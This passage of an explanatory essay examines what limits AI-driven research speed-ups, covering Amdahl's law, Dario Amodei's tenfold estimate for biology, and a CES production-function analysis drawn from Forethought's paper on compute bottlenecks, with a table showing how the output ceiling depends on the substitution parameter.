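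- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories, but too few results from accelerators to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict far ahead, even for a very powerful AI.
- People impose limits through laws, safety trials, habits and reluctance to change.
- Physical laws set limits such as the speed of light.

In the time formula, the slowness of the outside world and its institutions mostly increases *L*, the length of each wait. Missing data increases *n*, the number of waits, when each experiment depends on the result of the last. Complexity increases *W*, the amount of computing needed, often beyond what anyone could supply. Physical laws limit the processor and the channel as well as the experiment.

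Amodei thinks these limits will slow AI most at first, and gradually less as AI finds ways around them. For example, better laboratory models could replace some animal experiments, and better organised trials could take less time. He predicts AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. That is a tenfold speed-up, which is also the maximum under Amdahl's law when a tenth of the original time is unavoidable waiting.

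Some of Amodei's examples suggest that waiting has taken up less of the time than it seems to. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but they took about 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. No experiment had to run for 25 years, so faster or better thinking could have removed much of that delay. Clinical trials can also move quickly when a drug or vaccine works well and regulators hurry, as happened with the first Covid vaccines. Still, his tenfold figure is a judgement by the head of an AI company, and he doesn't derive it from measurements of how biologists spend their time.

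### How a scarce input caps output

Economists have a formula that covers both Amdahl's law and the ways of getting around it. The CES (constant elasticity of substitution) production function gives the output *Y* from two inputs, *K* and *Q*:

*Y* = [*αK^ρ* + (1 − *α*)*Q^ρ*]^(1/*ρ*)

Here *α* is the weight of the first input, and *ρ* measures how easily one input can replace the other. If *ρ* is below zero, more of one input can't fully make up for a shortage of the other, so when *K* stays at 1 and *Q* grows without limit, output approaches a ceiling of *α*^(1/*ρ*).

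Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies the formula to AI research, where *K* is the computing power available for experiments, *Q* is the amount of thinking by AI researchers, and *Y* is the pace of software progress. The following paragraphs use *K* for contact with the outside world instead. This substitution is an illustration, not a claim made by Forethought.

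So let *K* be the number of experiments and replies that the world supplies each year, and *Q* the amount of thinking. With *ρ* = −1 and *K* = 1, the formula becomes

*Y* = 1 / (*α* + (1 − *α*)/*Q*)

This is Amdahl's law, with *α* as the share of waiting. When *ρ* is closer to zero, thought can partly replace experiments, through better predictions or simulation. The table shows the effect when both inputs have equal weight (*α* = 0.5).

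| *ρ* | Output with 1,000 times as much thinking | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 3.8 | 4 |
| −0.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 32 | None |

The ceiling depends strongly on *ρ*. Forethought reports that economists' estimates for the wider economy range from −1.2 to −0.15. The research organisation Epoch AI used −0.4, a figure from American manufacturing, to argue that a shortage of computing would soon stop an explosion in AI software. Forethought considers a value between −0.2 and 0 more likely for AI research. With values in that range, the ceiling hardly matters until the amount of thinking has grown about 100,000-fold.

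Several of Forethought's reasons also apply to outside contact. Economists estimate *ρ* from cases in which the ratio of labour to capital changes about twofold, and nobody has tested the formula for changes by a factor of thousands. The estimates cover the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer or faster. Over longer periods, producers also find new methods that use less of the scarce input, as a mind would if it replaced most of its engine prototypes with simulations. This pushes *ρ* towards zero.

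Another of Forethought's main arguments does not carry over to research that depends on physical processes. More efficient AI software lets researchers run more experiments on the same chips, so the supply of experiments grows as the software improves, but better software does not make a mouse age faster or a bridge settle sooner. For such research, *ρ* is probably further below zero than Forethought's range for AI research, which would make the ceiling correspondingly lower. Mathematics and much of programming need little from the outside world, so *α* is close to zero and the ceiling may be too high to matter.
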